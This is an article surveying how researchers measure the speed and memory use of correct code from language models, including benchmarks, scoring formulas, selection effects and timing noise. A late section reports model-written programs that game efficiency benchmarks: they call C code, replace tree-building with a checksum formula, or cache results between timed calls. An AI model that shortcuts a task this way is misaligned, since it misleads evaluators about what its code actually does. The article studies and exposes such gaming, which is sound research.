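# Measuring the execution time and memory use of correct code written by language models

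## What is measured, and on which programs

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and many of them can write a working program from a description in plain English. Comparisons of these models have mostly checked whether the programs give the right output. But correct programs also use processor time and memory, and two correct programs for the same task can differ in running time by a factor of nearly fifty. Measuring such differences fairly is harder than checking the output.

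### One task, two correct programs

HumanEval, a set of Python exercises often used to compare language models, includes a function named `pairs_sum_to_zero`. It takes a list of integers and must return True if two different items add up to zero, and False otherwise. For the list [1, 3, 5, 0], it should return False.

The obvious program adds each pair of items in turn until a pair sums to zero or no pairs are left. The solution that comes with the exercise works this way, as does an answer from Anthropic's Opus model that earned full marks in *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), a study of how to send each coding task to a suitable model.

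Another program reads the list only once. It stores the numbers it has already read in a hash set, a data structure in which a lookup takes about the same time however many items it holds. For each new number, the program looks up the number's negative in the set. If the negative is there, the program returns True; if not, it adds the new number to the set. Because it does the lookup before adding the number, it never pairs a single zero with itself.

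On the four-item list, the first program checks six pairs and the second makes four lookups. Both return False almost instantly, and a pass/fail test gives them the same mark. On a list of 100,000 numbers with no matching pair, the first program checks about five billion pairs, while the second makes 100,000 lookups. The second program is faster but uses more memory. Its set may grow to hold all 100,000 numbers, while the first program needs almost no memory beyond the list itself.

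Gaps like this occur in code that models write. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, ran two LLM-written sorting programs on 100 test cases. Both passed every test, but one took 121 milliseconds and the other took 5,714. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs*, give the example of two programs that check whether a number is prime. GPT-3.5's program tried divisors only up to the number's square root, while Code Llama 34B's program tried every smaller number. Both are correct, but for a prime near one million, the first does about a thousand divisions and the second about a million.

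### What passing the tests means

A unit test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Earlier work had often compared the text of a generated program with a reference solution, but they argued that this fails because many different-looking programs do the same job. This variety also explains why correct programs can differ so much in execution time and memory use.

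A model usually writes a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so its success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. The standard score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem, counted how many passed, and calculated what share of all possible groups of k programs would include at least one that passed. If 20 of the 200 pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100.

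In this literature, a program is "functionally correct" if it gives the expected output on every test someone ran, which is weaker than being right on every input. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, nearly every pass rate fell, pass@1 by as much as 19.3%. Even with more tests, pass@k doesn't measure execution time or memory use, so the two versions of `pairs_sum_to_zero` count the same.

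### Time, memory and growth

Execution time is the clock time from the start of a run to its end. CPU time is the total time that processor cores spend working on the program. A program that waits one second for a disk has an execution time of at least a second and a CPU time close to zero. A program that keeps four cores busy for a second uses about four seconds of CPU time. Some researchers instead use the instruction count, which is the number of machine instructions that the processor completes during the run.

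Peak memory is the most memory a program uses at any moment of a run, and it determines whether the program can run on a given machine. It can vary widely between correct programs, as a task in *Substrate-Aware AI Agents* (2026) shows. The program must read a table of 8,000 rows with 1,024 numbers each and add up the distances between every two rows. Storing all the distances in one 8,000-by-8,000 table takes 256 million bytes for that table alone, so a program that does this cannot finish on a machine with a 128 MB limit, the limit the study gave models in half of its prompts. A program that works through the rows in blocks reaches the same total with a much lower peak. Some benchmarks also report the memory integral, which is memory use summed over the run, so a program that holds a lot of memory for a long time scores worse than one with a brief peak.

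How a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of the input usually matters more than their values on any one input. Programmers write n for the input size and describe growth by its leading term. The hash-set program does work in proportion to n, and the pair-by-pair program in proportion to n squared. HumanEval also has a version of the exercise with three numbers. The solution supplied with that problem tries every triple, so its work grows as n cubed. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a solution that goes through pairs and uses a hash set, so the work grows only as n squared.

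| Items in the list | Single items (n) | Pairs (n squared) | Triples (n cubed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 166,616,670,000 |

The table includes a row for six items because that is the length of the longest list in one efficiency benchmark's tests for the three-number exercise, as Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*. At that size there are 20 triples and 15 pairs, and the difference in running time may well disappear, since a hash-set lookup takes longer than an addition. Growth rates also leave out constant factors. A program that visits each pair once does half the work of one that visits each pair in both orders, yet the work grows as n squared in both. The growth rate therefore tells us which program is faster once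 inputs are large enough, but only measurement can show how large they must be.

### The usual procedure

Most studies follow the same steps. A researcher starts with a task, which consists of a description, a set of tests and a reference solution (a program known to be correct). The model receives the description and writes one or more programs. The researcher runs each program on the tests, normally in an isolated environment because nobody has vetted the code, and discards any that fail a test. The programs that pass every test then run again, often several times on the same inputs, while a tool records the time and memory each run uses. The researcher then compares these measurements with those of the reference solution or of another model's program for the same task.

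Studies differ in how many programs they have the model write. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) took one program from each model for each problem and language. Niu and colleagues took several for each HumanEval problem and timed the first one that passed. EvalPerf, a 2024 benchmark, by default has each model write 100 programs per task and measures up to 20 of the correct ones, provided that at least ten pass. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024), which introduced a method for training code models, used these settings. Timing the first program that passes is close to measuring what a user gets after retrying until the tests succeed, whereas measuring 20 programs better reflects the model's typical correct code.

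Studies repeat their measurements because timings vary from run to run, but they differ in how many runs they use. Niu and colleagues ran each program ten times on a simulated processor and took the average. Rua and colleagues repeated each measurement of time and energy seven times, and measured peak memory in a separate pass so that tracking memory would not affect the timing. Nearly all studies also set a time limit, since a generated program may never finish. Models rarely solve exactly the same problems, so many comparisons include only the problems that all the compared models solved correctly.

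Efficiency benchmarks differ widely in the reference solutions they use. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve LLM-written code, describes the reference as a fast human solution. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *EffiBench*, started from the top-starred answers in the discussion forum of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. Du and colleagues compared each program with a range of past LeetCode submissions, 18.4 per task on average. Qiu and colleagues had an expert write the best algorithms and implementations they could. HumanEval's own solutions were a poor reference for speed, since 34 of them exceeded the time limit on the team's heavier tests. Rua and colleagues found no set of human solutions that suited all their problems and languages, so they used the best correct program that any of their 13 models produced.

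The reference may be a popular forum answer or the best of 13 recent models, so taking 1.2 times as long as the reference can represent quite different achievements. The solution supplied with HumanEval for `pairs_sum_to_zero` checks every pair in both orders, so a model could match it exactly and still have written the slow kind of program.

### From correctness to cost

HumanEval measured only correctness, and the benchmarks that followed it mostly added problems or stricter tests. Several efficiency benchmarks appeared in 2024. Huang and colleagues gathered 1,000 LeetCode problems for EffiBench and measured execution time, peak memory and memory use integrated over the run for code from 42 models. Mercury, from Du and colleagues, also drew on LeetCode, with 256 tasks for evaluation, but measured only time. Qiu and colleagues built ENAMEL from 142 HumanEval problems, leaving out those where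 the work does not grow with the input, and tested programs on inputs of increasing size. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalPerf, which uses 121 tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection of entry-level Python problems. EvalPerf runs programs on inputs designed to require heavy computation and counts instructions instead of seconds.

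All four of those benchmarks used Python. Later work added other languages and other measurements. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered six languages with 623 competition problems and limited each run to 10 seconds and 1,024 MiB of memory. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code whose time or memory use grew with input size at a specified rate, and inferred the actual rate from measurements at many input sizes. *CodegenBench* (2026) compared generated code across three hardware platforms. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, counted thirteen studies that confirmed correctness before comparing energy use. In November 2026 Rua and colleagues measured time, peak memory and energy under one protocol for 13 models and seven languages. By then researchers had also begun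 to test the benchmarks themselves. Le and colleagues re-ran 1,538 tasks from the four benchmarks of 2024 to check whether the solutions labelled as faster really were. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) did something similar for benchmarks in which a model must speed up an existing code base. In one of these, SWE-Perf, many of the reference improvements changed the running time so little that a small shift in timing could erase them.

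Whether a measurement of time or memory supports any conclusion about a model depends on which programs are compared, how reliable the measurement is, and whether the test inputs reveal the difference between a good algorithm and a poor one. A function that returns False without looking at the list would outperform both versions of `pairs_sum_to_zero`, but it would be useless. A measurement may be unreliable when the program finishes in microseconds on a machine that is also doing other work. Test lists of only four or six numbers may be too short to show which algorithm is better.

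## Why only correct programs are compared

Suppose the task is to check whether a list contains two numbers that sum to zero. A function that always returns False is fast because it never looks for the pair, so its running time doesn't measure how long the search takes. Neither does the running time of a program that crashes on its first line. Researchers therefore measure only programs that pass every test, a rule called the correctness filter.

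Some wrong programs are much more plausible. Qiu and colleagues give the example of answering HumanEval's exercise on prime numbers with the Fermat test. To test n, the program raises a number such as 2 to the power n − 1 and checks whether dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of 1. Every odd prime passes. For n near one million, the test takes only a few dozen multiplications, so it is much faster than trial division. But some non-primes also pass. 2 to the power 10 is 1,024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, so 2 to the power 340 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. The program would report 341 as prime, though it equals 11 × 31. If no test includes a number like 341, this wrong program passes the filter and looks like the fastest correct answer.

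Failed programs are common enough to distort a comparison. Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSEffi-Bench*, gave 16 models 1,000 data-science tasks in Python. Of the programs they collected, 45.4% were correct, 32.9% gave a wrong answer, 20.4% stopped with an error and 1.3% ran out of time. Without a filter for correctness, more than half of the timings would have come from programs that failed the task. Du and colleagues sampled 1,280 programs from one model with 33 billion parameters, and Python couldn't load 234 of them because of mistakes such as mismatched brackets or text that broke off.

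A correctness filter that is too strict rejects correct programs. *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of time efficiency, required every output to match the expected text exactly. Under that rule, the supplied solutions to 1,894 of the 5,000 problems in the APPS collection conflicted with the problems' own tests, and the team dropped those problems. Du and colleagues left out tasks that allow more than one right answer. Rua and colleagues instead re-ran rejected programs, read the differences in output, and loosened the comparison where it was at fault. They now ignore stray spaces, accept independent lines in any order and allow tiny differences in decimal numbers.

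### A different set of problems for each model

Timing only correct programs makes each timing meaningful, but it also means that each model is timed only on the problems it solved. A weaker model tends to fail the harder problems, so its average leaves them out.

Suppose a benchmark has three problems, and we divide each program's execution time by that of the reference solution. Model A solves all three. Its programs take as long as the reference on the first two problems and four times as long on the third. Model B's programs take 1.5 times as long as the reference on the first two problems, and its program for the third fails.

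| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Problem 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Problem 3 | 4.0 | failed |
| Average over the problems each model solved (lower is better) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average over the common set (lower is better) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of reference time ÷ program time, with failures as zero (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.44 |

On the first average, B looks faster, although A's program was faster on every problem that both models solved. A's only slow program was for the problem that B couldn't solve, and A would have had the better average if it had failed there too. Many studies average ratios with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. Here it narrows the gap (1.59 for A, 1.5 for B), but B still looks faster.

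The same thing happened to a real model in Rua and colleagues' study, which counts each problem in each language as one cell. GPT-5.4 mini failed 80 of the 693 cells built from LeetCode problems, and 62 of those failures were on problems LeetCode rates as hard. It ranked second of 13 models when the team averaged each model's time ratios over the cells it had solved, but ninth when they compared models in pairs, using only the cells both had solved.

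Selection can begin before anyone compares programs. Peng and colleagues removed 2,223 APPS problems because all 14 of their models had failed them, then chose 300 of the rest, favouring problems that more models could solve. This was reasonable, because a problem yields no correct programs to time unless some model solves it. Still, a benchmark built this way measures efficiency on problems that models could solve at the time, which may not be the problems where a poor algorithm wastes the most time or memory.

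### Comparing on the common set

Comparing models only on the common set, the problems that all of them solved, removes the advantage a model gains by failing hard problems. The tasks are the same for every model, so a difference in average time can't come from a difference in difficulty. However, this excludes problem 3 from the example, so the comparison reflects neither A's success on it nor how slow A's solution was.

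The common set also shrinks as more models are compared. If each model failed a random tenth of the problems, two models would share 81% of them and 13 models would share about 25%. But real failures aren't random. In DSEffi-Bench, Gong and colleagues looked at six models that had each solved between 402 and 669 of the 1,000 tasks. All six had solved 131 of the same tasks, compared with the roughly 21 expected if their successes had been independent. This overlap slows the shrinkage, but it also suggests that the remaining tasks are the easier ones.

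All six models also had higher efficiency scores on the 131 shared tasks than on the full set of tasks each had solved. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved the fewest tasks but had the highest score of the six on its own solved tasks, which could be a selection effect. However, the six models ranked in the same order on the shared tasks, with Kimi K2.5 still first, so the team concluded that selection did not explain the result. That is convincing for those 131 tasks, but it doesn't show how the models would rank on the other 869, where at least one of the six has no correct program to time.

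*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, includes a similar check for code translation, where a model rewrites a program in another language. It tested 28 models on translations between C++, Java and Python. Models with higher pass rates tended to have lower time efficiency, with a correlation of −0.54. The weaker models could have looked more efficient because the problems they solved were easier. The team therefore repeated the calculation using only the models that passed at least 85% of tasks and only the 613 tasks that all of those models had solved. The correlation was −0.51, so the difference in problems probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. But this calculation excluded the weaker models as well as the unshared tasks, so it doesn't show the separate effect of either change.

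Comparing models two at a time keeps more of the data, because each comparison can use every problem that both models solved, even if other models failed it. Rua and colleagues treat each shared cell as a match, which the faster program wins unless the difference is within measurement noise. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn match results into ratings. It gives each language model a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. On the LeetCode problems, the typical pair shared 661 of the 693 cells.

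Duels also have weaknesses. A win by 5% counts as much as a win by a factor of fifty, so the team also reports the average time ratio for each pair. Each pair is compared on a slightly different set of problems, but the Bradley–Terry model assigns each language model a single strength for all of them. A model that solves few problems can also be hard to rank. On a second set of heavier programs, GPT-5.4 mini solved 24 of 70 cells. Its estimated chance of winning a duel was only 31%, but with so few shared cells, its difference from the leader was not statistically significant.

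### One score for correctness and speed

Another remedy is to report the pass rate alongside the speed. *EvoCodeBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports time and memory for accepted programs only and lists passes and timeouts separately. Rua and colleagues do much the same, and avoid assigning an arbitrary time to failed programs. The two figures are easy to interpret, but they don't show which model is better. In the example, A solves three problems at an average of 2.0 and B solves two at an average of 1.5, and a reader who sees only those numbers can't tell that A was faster on every problem both solved. Peng and colleagues argue that separate metrics make it hard to weigh correct but slow code against fast code that is less often correct, and they propose a single metric for both.

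The combined score in the last row of the example is one way to measure correctness and speed together. Each correct program scores the reference time divided by its own time, and each failure scores zero, so failing a hard problem can no longer raise the average. A gets (1 + 1 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.75 and B gets (0.67 + 0.67 + 0) / 3 = 0.44.

Du and colleagues built Mercury's metric, which they call Beyond, on the same principle. For each task they time the past LeetCode submissions on their own machine. A correct program then scores

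(slowest time − program's time) / (slowest time − fastest time),

where the slowest and fastest times come from the past solutions. A program faster than all of them scores 1, and a program slower than all of them scores 0. A program that fails any test also scores 0. Beyond is the average over all tasks and all the programs sampled from the model. If the past solutions range from 100 to 1,100 milliseconds, a correct program that takes 300 milliseconds scores 0.8.

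The formula uses only the fastest and slowest times, although Du and colleagues describe the score as a percentile. Suppose the past solutions took 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,100 milliseconds. The 300-millisecond program scores 0.8, though it is faster than only one of the five. The score would match the percentile if running times were spread evenly between the fastest and slowest, which the team lists as a simplifying assumption.

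One very slow solution can thus push nearly every other score towards 1. This became a serious problem in DSEffi-Bench, where a program that calls the right library function may be hundreds of times faster than one that loops through the data in Python. Gong and colleagues pooled all the correct programs from their 16 models with a human reference, about 29 per task. In the median task the slowest took 14.5 times as long as the fastest, and in a tenth of the tasks the factor was 522 or more. With Mercury's linear formula, 46.6% of the correct programs scored above 0.95. They replaced each time with its logarithm:

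(log slowest − log program's time) / (log slowest − log fastest).

If the fastest program for a task needs 1 millisecond and the slowest needs 522, a program that needs 20 milliseconds scores 0.96 on the linear scale, even though it takes twenty times as long as the fastest. On the logarithmic scale it scores 0.52. The logarithmic scale treats equal ratios equally, so going from 1 to 10 milliseconds lowers the score as much as going from 10 to 100. With this scale, the median score fell to 0.74, which leaves room to tell good programs from mediocre ones.

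Both versions depend on which solutions are in the pool, and in DSEffi-Bench the pool includes the programs under test. If the extremes are 1 and 10 milliseconds, a program that takes 3.2 milliseconds scores about 0.5. If a new model then adds a correct program that takes 100 milliseconds, the first program's score rises to about 0.75. The team says to recompute every model's score whenever someone adds a model, so scores from before and after an addition aren't comparable. Rua and colleagues instead froze their reference solutions, so old ratios stay fixed, but a later model can beat the reference.

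#### Separating the two parts again

If failed programs score zero, readers cannot tell from the average whether a model lost points through wrong code or slow code. DSEffi-Bench and TRACE therefore also report an average over passing programs only, which DSEffi-Bench calls Beyond|Pass. Beyond, the average that includes the zeros, equals the pass rate multiplied by Beyond|Pass. GPT-5.4 solved 66.9% of the DSEffi-Bench tasks and scored 71.7% on them, so its Beyond is 48.0%.

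Whether failures count as zero or are left out can change which model scores higher. In TRACE, Gong and colleagues used Mercury's linear formula for both time and memory. Claude 4 with reasoning passed 95.5% of tasks, and CodeLlama 34B passed 69.3%. When failures counted as zero, Claude led on time by 49.6 to 42.2, but over passing translations only, CodeLlama led by 60.9 to 51.9. The first comparison is closer to what someone gets from a single request. The second describes the correct code, but it brings back the selection effect because each model is scored only on the translations it got right.

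Beyond is the product of the pass rate and the passing-only score, so whichever varies more between models has more influence on the ranking. In DSEffi-Bench, pass rates ranged from 17.1% to 66.9%, almost a factor of four, while passing-only scores ranged from 42.6% to 73.6%. Beyond therefore reflects correctness more than speed. Kimi K2.5 had the best passing-only score of all 16 models, but its Beyond score (29.6%) was slightly lower than that of DeepSeek-V3.2 (30.4%), whose passing-only score was nearly 20 points lower.

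Mercury's own way of isolating speed is less reliable. Du and colleagues subtract Beyond from the pass rate and call the difference the gap, reasoning that an ideal model would have none. But a failed program adds nothing to the gap, so a model can have a smaller gap because it fails more often. CodeLlama 7B had a gap of 9.3 points and passed 37% of the time, while DeepSeek-Coder 33B had a gap of 18.5 points and passed 67% of the time. Dividing Beyond by the pass rate instead gives 75% for CodeLlama and 72% for DeepSeek-Coder, so most of the apparent difference came from how often the models failed.

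### Programs that run out of time

A program that hits the time limit has no measured execution time. If the researcher stops it after ten seconds, it might have needed eleven, or it might contain an endless loop. Statisticians call its execution time right-censored because we know only a lower bound.

Qiu and colleagues criticise two earlier studies, by Niu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, for using execution times without allowing for programs stopped at the time limit. Recording the limit as the execution time makes such a program look faster than it is. Suppose the reference solutions to ten problems take one second each. A model's programs match that time on nine problems, but its program for the tenth would need an hour. With a ten-second limit, the recorded average is 1.9 times the reference, while the true average is about 361 times. Raising the limit would increase the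 recorded average without any change to the code.

Their benchmark, ENAMEL, avoids the problem with a score that reaches zero at the limit. For inputs of a given size, a correct program scores

(limit − program's time) / (limit − reference time),

or zero if it reaches the limit. Both times are for the slowest test at that size. With a ten-second limit and a one-second reference, a program that takes one second scores 1, one that takes 5.5 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 9.9 seconds scores about 0.01. The hour-long program scores 0, as it would if it needed a year, so nobody has to guess its true time. A program's overall score is an average over ENAMEL's input sizes that gives each size a weight for its difficulty.

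The method does not recover the missing information, because a program that would have finished a moment after the limit gets the same zero as an endless loop. The score also depends on how long the limit is. Qiu and colleagues set it as a fixed multiple of the reference solution's longest time. A program that takes 1.5 times as long as the reference scores 0.5 if the limit is twice the reference time, and 0.97 if the limit is twenty times the reference time.

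Benchmarks also differ on whether a timeout is a wrong answer or a slow one. ENAMEL first checks programs on small inputs. A program that gets those right but runs out of time on larger ones counts as correct for pass@k, but scores zero for every size it doesn't finish. DSEffi-Bench counts a program as failed if it exceeds five seconds on any test, and TRACE does the same at 180 seconds or 4,096 megabytes of memory.

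Treating timeouts as failures can raise a model's passing-only average when its code gets slower. Suppose a model writes two correct programs that score 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If the slower one hit the time limit, it would be excluded and the average would rise to 0.9. This distortion was probably small in DSEffi-Bench, where only 1.3% of programs timed out, but it could matter more on a benchmark with heavier inputs or a shorter time limit.

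### Scoring several attempts

A user who can generate ten programs and keep the fastest correct one cares more about the best of the ten than about their average. The pass@k metric already treats correctness this way, and two benchmarks extend the idea to speed.

Peng and colleagues define efficient@k as the chance that at least one of k programs is both correct and faster than the best known solution, judging speed by instruction count. They calculate it in the same way as pass@k, but count only programs that meet both conditions. Suppose a model writes 20 programs for a problem, 10 are correct, and 4 of those beat the best known solution. Then pass@1 is 50% and efficient@1 is 20%, while pass@5 is 98% and efficient@5 is 72%. Efficient@k can never exceed pass@k, because every program it counts must be correct.

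Efficient@k is a pass-fail measure, so a program that narrowly fails to beat the best known solution counts the same as one that is a thousand times slower. The threshold is also harder to meet on some problems in the benchmark than on others. Problems that ask for a single function have one known solution each, while those that ask for a complete program have about 67 on average, and the best of 67 is much harder to beat than the only one. Peng and colleagues found that models write less efficient code for complete programs, but the stricter threshold may account for some of that difference when the measure is efficient@k.

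Qiu and colleagues keep the scale in eff@k, the expected best score among k programs, where each correct program has its ENAMEL score and each wrong one has zero. To estimate it, they generate a larger number of programs, n, and average the best score over every possible group of k. If they generated only k programs and took the highest score, the result would depend heavily on luck.

There is no need to list the groups. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The score in position r is the best of a group only when the group includes that program and takes its other k − 1 members from the r − 1 programs below it. The number of such groups is "r − 1 choose k − 1", out of "n choose k" groups in all. The estimate is therefore

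eff@k = the sum, for r from k to n, of [C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × (score in position r),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose four programs score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the first is wrong. There are six possible pairs. The best score is 0.9 in three of them, 0.5 in two and 0.2 in one, so eff@2 is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.65. eff@1 is the average score, 0.4. pass@1 is 75%, and pass@2 is 100% because every pair includes at least one correct program. If every correct program scored 1, eff@k would equal pass@k.

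Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and that its variance is at most k/n times that of the direct method. Generating 100 programs to estimate eff@10 therefore cuts the variance to a tenth or less. Because the binomial coefficients become unwieldy for large n, they compute each weight from the previous one. The highest score gets weight k/n, and the weight for each lower position r is the weight just above it multiplied by 1 − (k − 1)/r. In the example this gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, as before.

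Results from 2024 models show that the new measure, eff@k, can rank models differently from the old one, pass@k. GPT-4 had a higher pass@1 than GPT-4 Turbo (0.831 against 0.796) but a lower eff@1 (0.454 against 0.470). Rankings by eff@k can also change with k, the number of programs generated per problem. With one program per problem, Llama 3 70B scored slightly above Mixtral 8x22B, at 0.438 against 0.407. With ten, Mixtral was ahead by 0.575 to 0.526. A ranking by eff@k therefore applies only to users who generate about k programs per problem and can tell which of the correct ones is fastest.

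### What passing does not prove

All these scores rely on tests to determine which programs are correct, and the tests are sometimes too weak to catch errors. Other researchers had used the solutions supplied with HumanEval and HumanEval+, the version with many more tests, as the standard. Qiu and colleagues wrote stricter tests and found that 11 of the HumanEval solutions and 4 of the HumanEval+ solutions were wrong.

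A program can also print the right output without doing the work that the benchmark is meant to measure. In November 2026, Rua and colleagues found five such programs among answers to the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a set of demanding tasks used to compare programming languages. For n-body, a task that simulates the motion of planets, Claude Opus 5.5's Python answer compiled and called C code, and ran 64 times faster than the next fastest Python program. Another task, binary-trees, requires a program to build many trees in memory and print a checksum for each batch. The checksum is essentially the number of nodes, which can be calculated with a short formula. Four programs, three from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and one from GPT-5.5, used a formula instead of building the trees, and ran between 22 and 262 times faster than the fastest program that built them.

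Whether these programs are wrong depends on what the task is. Someone who only needed the checksums would prefer the formula, just as someone with a long list would prefer the hash-set version of `pairs_sum_to_zero`. But the Benchmarks Game task is meant to test memory allocation, and a program that allocates nothing is little evidence of how well a model handles it. Comparing outputs can't distinguish a better algorithm from an evasion of the task, so a person has to read the code. Rua and colleagues excluded all five programs from the speed comparisons but left them in the pass rates. If they had kept the n-body program as the reference solution, the best ordinary Python answer would have had a ratio of 64 instead of 1.

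The team had found the five by reviewing any program that ran at least twice as fast as the median of the others in its cell. That rule works only when shortcuts are rare. Among 8,720 accepted LeetCode programs, a separate search found 31 that stored results from one call and reused them in the next. The team times each program by calling it repeatedly on the same input, so a program that stores results has little to do after the first call. One Java program took 31 nanoseconds per call, while a C++ program for the same problem took 2,500. The twofold rule had caught only 13 of the 31, because most of the Java and C# answers to one problem stored results, which made the median fast too. When the team re-ran 30 of the programs with a fresh object for each call, the typical program ran 30 times slower. The overall ranking barely changed, since the 31 programs came from only three problems.

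Some errors appear only on inputs larger than those used in the tests. Rua and colleagues check Benchmarks Game programs on small inputs and then time them on much larger ones. During timing, they normally check only that the program exits without an error. To find out what this misses, they ran all 735 accepted programs at the larger size and compared the outputs with those of a C++ reference. All matched except two n-body programs by Grok 4.6, one in Java and one in PHP, which gave Jupiter a slightly wrong starting position. This changed the initial energy by 0.00000007, well within the permitted error of 0.000001. After 15 million steps the error had grown to 0.0000014, and the programs failed.

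## How repeated runs separate speed from noise

Two runs of the same program on the same input almost never take exactly the same time. If one program finishes 5% sooner than another, it may do less work, or the machine may have been less busy. Repeating the measurement helps show which explanation is right, but it removes only some kinds of error.

### Why one program takes different times

An operating system shares the processor among programs, so it may pause the program under test while another runs. The processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories much faster than main memory, and a program runs faster when an earlier run has left its data there. The processor also raises its clock frequency for short bursts and lowers it when it gets hot.

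Before a Python program can run its first line, the operating system also has to create a process and load the interpreter, which can take far longer than the function under test. Java, C# and JavaScript normally use just-in-time compilation, which translates the parts of a program that run most often into machine code during execution. Early calls to a function are therefore slower than later ones, and the result depends on which calls the researcher times.

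Some of these effects slow one run but not the next, which causes random error. Averaging reduces this error, and using four times as many independent runs halves it. Systematic error affects every run in the same way, so averaging does not reduce it. If each measurement includes 20 milliseconds of start-up, so does the average of a thousand runs. Two programs that need 1 and 2 milliseconds then appear to need 21 and 22, so the slower one seems to take only about 5% longer when it actually takes twice as long.

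Systematic error can also come from easily overlooked details, such as the order in which a build tool joins the compiled parts of a program. That order determines where the code sits in memory, which affects how well the caches work. Mytkowicz, Sweeney and colleagues (2008), in *Observer Effect and Measurement Bias in Performance Analysis*, warned that such errors can survive even when researchers control the environment, repeat every measurement and use statistics. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!*, showed that a harmless-looking change of set-up could lead to a wrong conclusion. They surveyed 133 recent papers on computer systems and found that none of those with experimental results dealt with the problem adequately. They suggest, among other remedies, repeating the comparison under many randomly varied set-ups, so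 that a hidden systematic error becomes a random one that researchers can see and average.

### How large the noise can be

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) measured timing noise in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* while building PIE, a collection of C++ program pairs in which the second program is a faster version of the first. To see how often ordinary timing reports a false improvement, they used the benchmarking tool Hyperfine to time 500 pairs in which both programs were identical, so the true speedup was always 1. The measured speedup averaged 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and reached 1.91 for the top 5% of pairs. The 1.91 figure describes that top 5% as a group, so individual pairs may have differed by more, although Peng and colleagues cite it as the most that two timings can differ.

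Part of the 1.12 comes from averaging ratios. If noise makes one timing twice the other, the ratio is 2 or 0.5 depending on which program comes first. The two ratios average 1.25 (their geometric mean is 1), although the programs are equally fast. Still, PIE counts a program as improved if it is at least 10% faster, and with this much noise an unchanged program could pass that threshold by chance.

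Measuring CPU time instead of clock time doesn't remove the noise. PIE's programs come from CodeNet, a collection of competition entries with recorded CPU times. Shypula and colleagues found two CodeNet entries with identical code and the same environment whose recorded times differed by a factor of 2.44.

Noise distorts results more when a researcher keeps only the fastest of several programs. If a model writes eight equally fast programs and timings vary by 5%, the lowest of the eight timings will typically be about 7% below the true value. Reporting that timing would mistake luck for an improvement in speed. The researcher can avoid this by timing the chosen program again and using only the new timings.

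Public judges can be noisier still. Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode's judge five times. The slowest reading was 1.26 times the fastest for the typical program and 8.5 times in the worst case. If readings follow a bell curve, a factor of 1.26 across five readings corresponds to a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 10%. The team used LeetCode's judge to check correctness on these problems but built its own system for timing.

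Noise in an online judge's measurements can even affect which programs count as correct. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 16,000 LeetCode verdicts on programs from 16 models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. About 8% of the programs exceeded the time or memory limit, and they note that such verdicts can differ between two submissions of identical code.

### Simulated processors and instruction counts

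After the experiment with identical pairs, Shypula and colleagues switched from timing programs on real hardware to using gem5, which simulates a processor in detail and calculates how long a program would take on it. A program that makes no random choices gets the same time on every run, so there is no random error to average out. *ECO* (2025), a later method for prompting models to speed up code, also uses gem5 for this reason, although it takes more computation than ordinary timing tools.

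PIE needed over 42.8 million simulations, so it left out test cases that took more than two minutes in the simulator. Those were probably among the most demanding inputs, where a poor algorithm wastes the most time. A simulator can also have systematic errors. If it models a cache badly, it will give the same wrong time on every run.

Counting instructions is an easier way to get stable measurements on a real machine. For their benchmark COFFE, Peng and colleagues ran each known correct solution from four collections 12 times on the ordinary correctness tests. They dropped the highest and lowest measurements and calculated the coefficient of variation of the other ten.

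| Collection | Variation in execution time | Variation in instruction count | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 5.65% | 0.005% | 1.00 |
| MBPP | 5.31% | 0.004% | 1.00 |
| Code Contests | 2.37% | 0.003% | 0.99 |
| APPS | 2.47% | 0.003% | 0.96 |

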